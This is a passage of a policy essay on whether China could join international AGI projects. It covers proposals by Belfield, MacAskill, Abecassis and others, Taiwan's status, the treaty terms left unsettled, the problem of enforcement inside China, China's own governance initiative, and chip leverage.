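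Belfield describes one such check when discussing domestic regulation. An auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared run. Suppose the partnership says that a million chips are idle but is secretly using 1% of them. If Chinese auditors test 500 chips at random, the chance that they pick no busy chips is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The method works only on chips the auditors know about, so they would also need a reliable register of chips.

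These measures could show China that the partnership was keeping its promises, but the partnership would have promised China very little. China might worry most about the training runs that the partnership announced openly. A redacted report that a new model was both safe and extremely capable could make Beijing more alarmed.

Belfield also proposes a separate treaty that would, in principle, let a country import advanced chips once it regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard. But Belfield writes that the treaty, like the partnership, would keep China from competing at the frontier. If China met the standard and still could not buy the chips, other countries would have reason to doubt that access really depended on regulation.

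The plan for mid-sized powers covers China in less detail. Abecassis and colleagues class both China and the United States as "frontier AI states" that could exploit the countries depending on them, and they want to stop either from setting the world's rules alone. They also see a lesson in the Chinese company DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier while spending less. A partnership designed for independence from China has no obvious reason to admit it. But Abecassis and colleagues leave open whether Chinese scientists could join as research partners, and whether Taiwan, with its engineers and chip factories, would count as a bridge power.

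### An invitation to China, and Taiwan's place

MacAskill's plan for Forethought is the only one of these designs that changes its list of founders to attract China. He leaves out Taiwan, although it is as essential to the chip supply as the four countries he includes for their role in it. He also leaves out China, because he presumes that the United States would refuse to have it as a founder. His draft treaty invites China, Taiwan and the European Union to join later, and lists Taiwan as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the Olympic Games.

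The invitation goes to "economic areas", which avoids the question of whether Taiwan is a state. The question still matters for voting, because among later members only countries can vote. If China insisted that Taiwan was not a country, Taiwan might buy equity but get no vote. The same dispute could affect the part of the reserve that MacAskill would divide equally among countries. TSMC is large enough to invest as a company, but it would not get a vote either.

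Part of Forethought's plan is also less friendly to China. MacAskill wants chipmaking countries to promise not to supply states that lose their good standing, and he gives "potentially China, Russia" as examples. He concedes that his project is less likely to include China than a UN-led one, and that this could lead to a race or a conflict. He still prefers his plan because he thinks it is more feasible, would require fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and could not stall in the Security Council, where China has a veto.

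The real Intelsat faced the same rivalry. The government in Taipei took part in its early years. In 1971 the UN recognised the government in Beijing as China's only representative, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) followed in 1972. Intelsat's permanent agreement let any ITU member join without a vote, so Beijing did not need the members' approval when it joined in 1977. Taiwan has no seat in the organisation today, but non-members could use the satellites at the same rates, so Taiwan could keep using them without a seat.

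Intelsat thus left another body to decide who represented China, and its service rules protected whoever was left out. Under MacAskill's treaty, the members would settle any dispute over an applicant themselves, and those left out would have no such protection. If Taiwan stayed outside, it could buy access to some of the project's models, but one of his rules would bar it from buying frontier chips, including those that TSMC makes.

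| Proposal | China's position | Taiwan's position |
|---|---|---|
| Global AGI Agency (Bullock) | One of three leaders in the 2024 plan | Not mentioned in the summary |
| IAIGO (Christoph) | Can join; probably has a guaranteed council seat | Not mentioned in the summary |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Possible champion | Not mentioned |
| US-led Allied Partnership (Belfield) | Adversary that may receive information | Founding ally |
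| Mid-sized-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | A power from which members want independence | Not mentioned |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Invited as a later member | Invited as a later member, as "Chinese Taipei" |

### Eight missing terms

A Chinese official deciding whether to recommend joining would want to settle at least eight points. MacAskill's treaty comes closest to covering them, so it also shows most clearly what is missing.

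- **Past training runs.** A single unapproved run above the limit could disqualify an outsider from benefits, while the duties of members concern only future runs. China could therefore join after such a run. But if the members rejected it, it might not qualify as a non-member in good standing either.
- **Alleged cyberattacks.** American officials have repeatedly accused China of breaking into American networks, and Beijing denies it. Forethought's treaty withholds benefits from a country that has attacked a member, but it sets no standard of proof and no time limit. If an old accusation were enough, China could lose its good standing on the first day.
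- **Inspection.** China would want to know who could enter its data centres and whether Chinese inspectors could enter American ones. Belfield's model for monitoring is the START treaties, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear weapons. But Belfield describes only what the partnership would reveal, and not what China would have to show in return.
- **Relief from chip controls.** Members of MacAskill's project could buy frontier chips. This may be the most valuable part of the offer to China, since the United States has restricted its purchases of advanced chips since 2022. The treaty does not specify whether the controls would end when China signed, after inspections or in stages. China might give up its own training runs and then wait years for the chips.
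- **A cap on votes.** Later members can buy 23% of the equity, with no limit for any one country. If the project raised $1 trillion, that stake would cost $230 billion. Abecassis and colleagues report that China was expected to spend nearly $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, so it could probably afford the whole 23%. The founders would be likely to add a cap, and China would want to know the figure before it applied.
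- **Taiwan's status.** China and Taiwan both belong to the World Trade Organization, so shared membership is possible. But Beijing might object to a separate Taiwanese vote on AI with military uses, and Taiwan might refuse to supply a project that gave China a vote and gave it none.
- **A veto on entry.** Under MacAskill's plan, the nine founders could together exclude a willing China. Whether the United States could do so alone depends on which version of the voting rule applies. Hausenloy and colleagues set no rule at all, which leaves open whether one hostile member could block China.
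- **What follows a refusal.** China might have to disclose its chips and past training runs when it applied. If the members then turned it down, they would keep the information. None of the designs promises China a reason, an appeal or a date for trying again.

### Room to negotiate, or an empty offer?

These gaps may be useful. Governments rarely accept terms that foreign researchers have fixed for them, and a published cap on Chinese votes or a formula for Taiwan would give opponents in both countries something to attack. Details also become outdated quickly. A compute limit that looked cautious in 2023 might cover ordinary commercial models by the time negotiators met. Most of the proposals are also explicitly tentative, so they can't be expected to include a complete offer to Beijing.

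China could reasonably see the same gaps as a trap. It would be giving up its largest training runs for benefits whose value it could not estimate. Washington could welcome China in principle and then propose a price, an inspection system and a cap on votes that Beijing was bound to reject. This would not break any promise, because the invitation never specified those terms.

It is more reasonable for a proposal to leave out numbers than procedures. Negotiators can set a price or a cap later, when they know what the project is worth. A first draft could include a deadline for answering applications, a written reason for any refusal and a right of appeal, none of which would burden the founders much. MacAskill does seem to want China to join, since he leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make that more likely, but his intentions would not bind the American government.

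### Could China enforce such a treaty at home?

Even if generous terms persuaded China to sign an agreement, it might not be able to enforce it. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique written for a research contest that Apart Research ran with ControlAI, examines this problem for *A Narrow Path*, the plan for a 20-year ban on superintelligence. The critique argues that writers on AI treaties too often treat states as abstract players, and looks at how officials and companies in China actually behave.

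**Regulators.** *A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". These regulators could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. The critic doubts that any Chinese regulator could be this independent. In 2020, China's securities regulator blocked the stock-market launch of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulation. The critic attributes the decision to pressure from central authorities. The critic also cites a 2025 report that describes AI enforcement in China as "selective and uneven" and driven by campaigns.

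The proposed remedy is to require competence and openness to checks instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way. Its regulators belong to ministries led by the Communist Party, but they work alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out inspections there.

**Local governments.** Even if Beijing signed a treaty, much of the daily enforcement would fall to local officials, who advance their careers by bringing in growth and investment. During a campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry. They stopped only when the central government sent its own inspectors. A province could protect an AI company in the same way. Anhui, for example, strongly supports the speech-technology company iFlytek.

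The critic suggests that an international agency offer local officials equipment and training, which would also let it observe them without openly accusing them of cheating. Central inspection teams could help too. The critic is less sure about giving the Communist Party a larger role. Research on food safety has linked more involvement by Party members to more transparent regulation, but a larger role would also give more power to the leadership that might later abandon the treaty.

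**Companies.** A laboratory might train several models just below the limit, partly on grey-market chips, and combine them into a stronger one after passing an audit. It might also get better answers from a small model by letting it compute longer, which a limit on training does not cover. As evidence that Chinese companies evade rules, the critique cites the retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited security flaws in Android phones to collect data and interfere with rival apps.

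Developers could save copies of a model's weights at regular intervals for inspectors to compare with the declared training run. Inspectors could also check training logs, and chips could record how they were used. Chinese chipmakers and data centres would have to install and run these tools, so the tools would work only if the Chinese government was willing to police its own companies. The critic suggests that the Party committees inside technology firms could help it do so.

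This is the weakest of the four parts. It is uncertain how much ability a developer would gain by combining separately trained models. The critique also does not compare Chinese companies with American ones, which have reasons to evade a costly rule too. The loophole for models that compute for longer would exist in every country.

**The national government.** China might keep to the treaty for as long as it needed foreign chips, and leave once it could make its own. The critic offers three precedents:

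- North Korea gave up its membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty once it was able to build a bomb.
- The United States abandoned a treaty with Moscow that restricted defences against missiles, because it had come to want those defences more.
- Russia quit an agreement on conventional forces in Europe that stood in the way of its regional aims.

*A Narrow Path* considers this danger in its second stage, after countries have set up the treaty system. The critic wants incentives from the start. Countries that left would face sanctions and trade restrictions. Those that stayed would get advanced chips with built-in controls, roles in the shared GUARD project, exclusive use of models that had passed safety tests, and an early promise to share the profits of AGI.

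Chips with built-in controls would still provide some leverage after delivery, but they might push China to make its own chips sooner. The other rewards would last longer, provided the project stayed ahead of what China could build alone.

*Local detours on a narrow path* warns against concluding that China cannot be a partner. Telling Chinese negotiators that they are unwilling or unable to comply could signal bad faith before talks begin, and could make the prediction come true. According to the paper, the United States and the leading AI companies may currently be a larger obstacle to an agreement. The United States also needs foreign approval less than China does, so the concern that a country might leave a treaty applies first to the United States. China's centralised system could be an advantage, because a firm order from Beijing might control Chinese laboratories more tightly than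 an American company's board can control its managers.

### What China has proposed

China has its own plan for international cooperation on AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same event. President Xi Jinping promoted the organisation at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that November.

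In the 2025 announcement, Chinese officials said the headquarters might be in Shanghai and stressed the needs of developing countries. They invited interested governments to work out the arrangements with them but gave no detailed membership rules. The announcement therefore leaves the terms for poor countries about as unclear as MacAskill's treaty leaves the terms for China.

The organisation is a body for cooperation and governance, and China did not present it as a joint project to build AGI, but it could still compete with such a project for members. In MacAskill's project, China would be a latecomer with at most 23% of the equity, while in its own organisation it would be the founder and probably the host. Countries that resented being left out of the project's nine founders might prefer to help write the rules in Shanghai. MacAskill's draft does not forbid countries to belong to both.

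China has also created a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it a significant victory for a group of Chinese experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks, but sees a tension between its international safety work and the government's focus on development at home. Carnegie also thinks its creation suggests that ideas about AI safety can spread between political systems without a treaty. Chinese specialists could therefore work with a joint project on shared safety tests even while the question of membership remained deadlocked.

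The United States and China have agreed to talk, and a discussion of AI governance and safety was one of the main results of their May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. But the two leaders' support creates only a channel for talks. For practical cooperation, each side needs agencies that can test models, agree on thresholds, balance economic and security interests and authorise the next step. The Asia Society adds that changes of administration make this harder in the United States, because senior officials leave too.

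For a joint AGI project, these agencies would have to agree on chips, inspections and Taiwan, which is far more than a dialogue requires. The Beijing summit produced an agreement to discuss safety. Two months later, in July, Brookings was still describing a widening divide between the two countries.

### How much leverage do chips still give?

Most of the designs assume that China would accept limits in return for better chips or better AI. The United States has a large lead in chips. It had almost five times as much AI computing power as China in October 2025, according to the figures Abecassis and colleagues use. A blog article, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, puts the advantage at about ten times and growing.

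The lead in models is much smaller. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues wrote that some open models trailed the best closed ones by three months in certain capabilities. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, found a similar gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

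A country can therefore have models close to the best even if it is far behind in chips. National chip totals are a poor guide to the size of any one training run, and Chinese companies may concentrate their chips on a few models or train on the outputs of American ones. Even so, withholding chips has evidently not kept China far behind the frontier.

API access would therefore be a weak reason for China to join. China would get models about three months before it could expect to match them, but it would depend on a supplier that could cut it off. API access would be worth more to a country with no models of its own.

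The small gap also makes China more important to the project. MacAskill wants a monopoly partly so that the developers can pause without losing their lead. If China stayed outside and kept its present pace, a single three-month pause could erase the whole lead. The founders might then have to offer China much better terms than a later member with a capped vote would normally get, or give up the option of pausing.

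Chips still matter for other reasons. Raschka's comparison covers only publicly available models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones. Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run at once. If AI comes to do most AI research, a country with five times the chips could run roughly five times as many AI researchers, and a three-month gap might widen quickly. In that case, China would do better to bargain now, while its models are close behind. If Chinese factories learn to make advanced chips in large numbers before that happens, China would gain by waiting, and the United States would have more reason to hurry.
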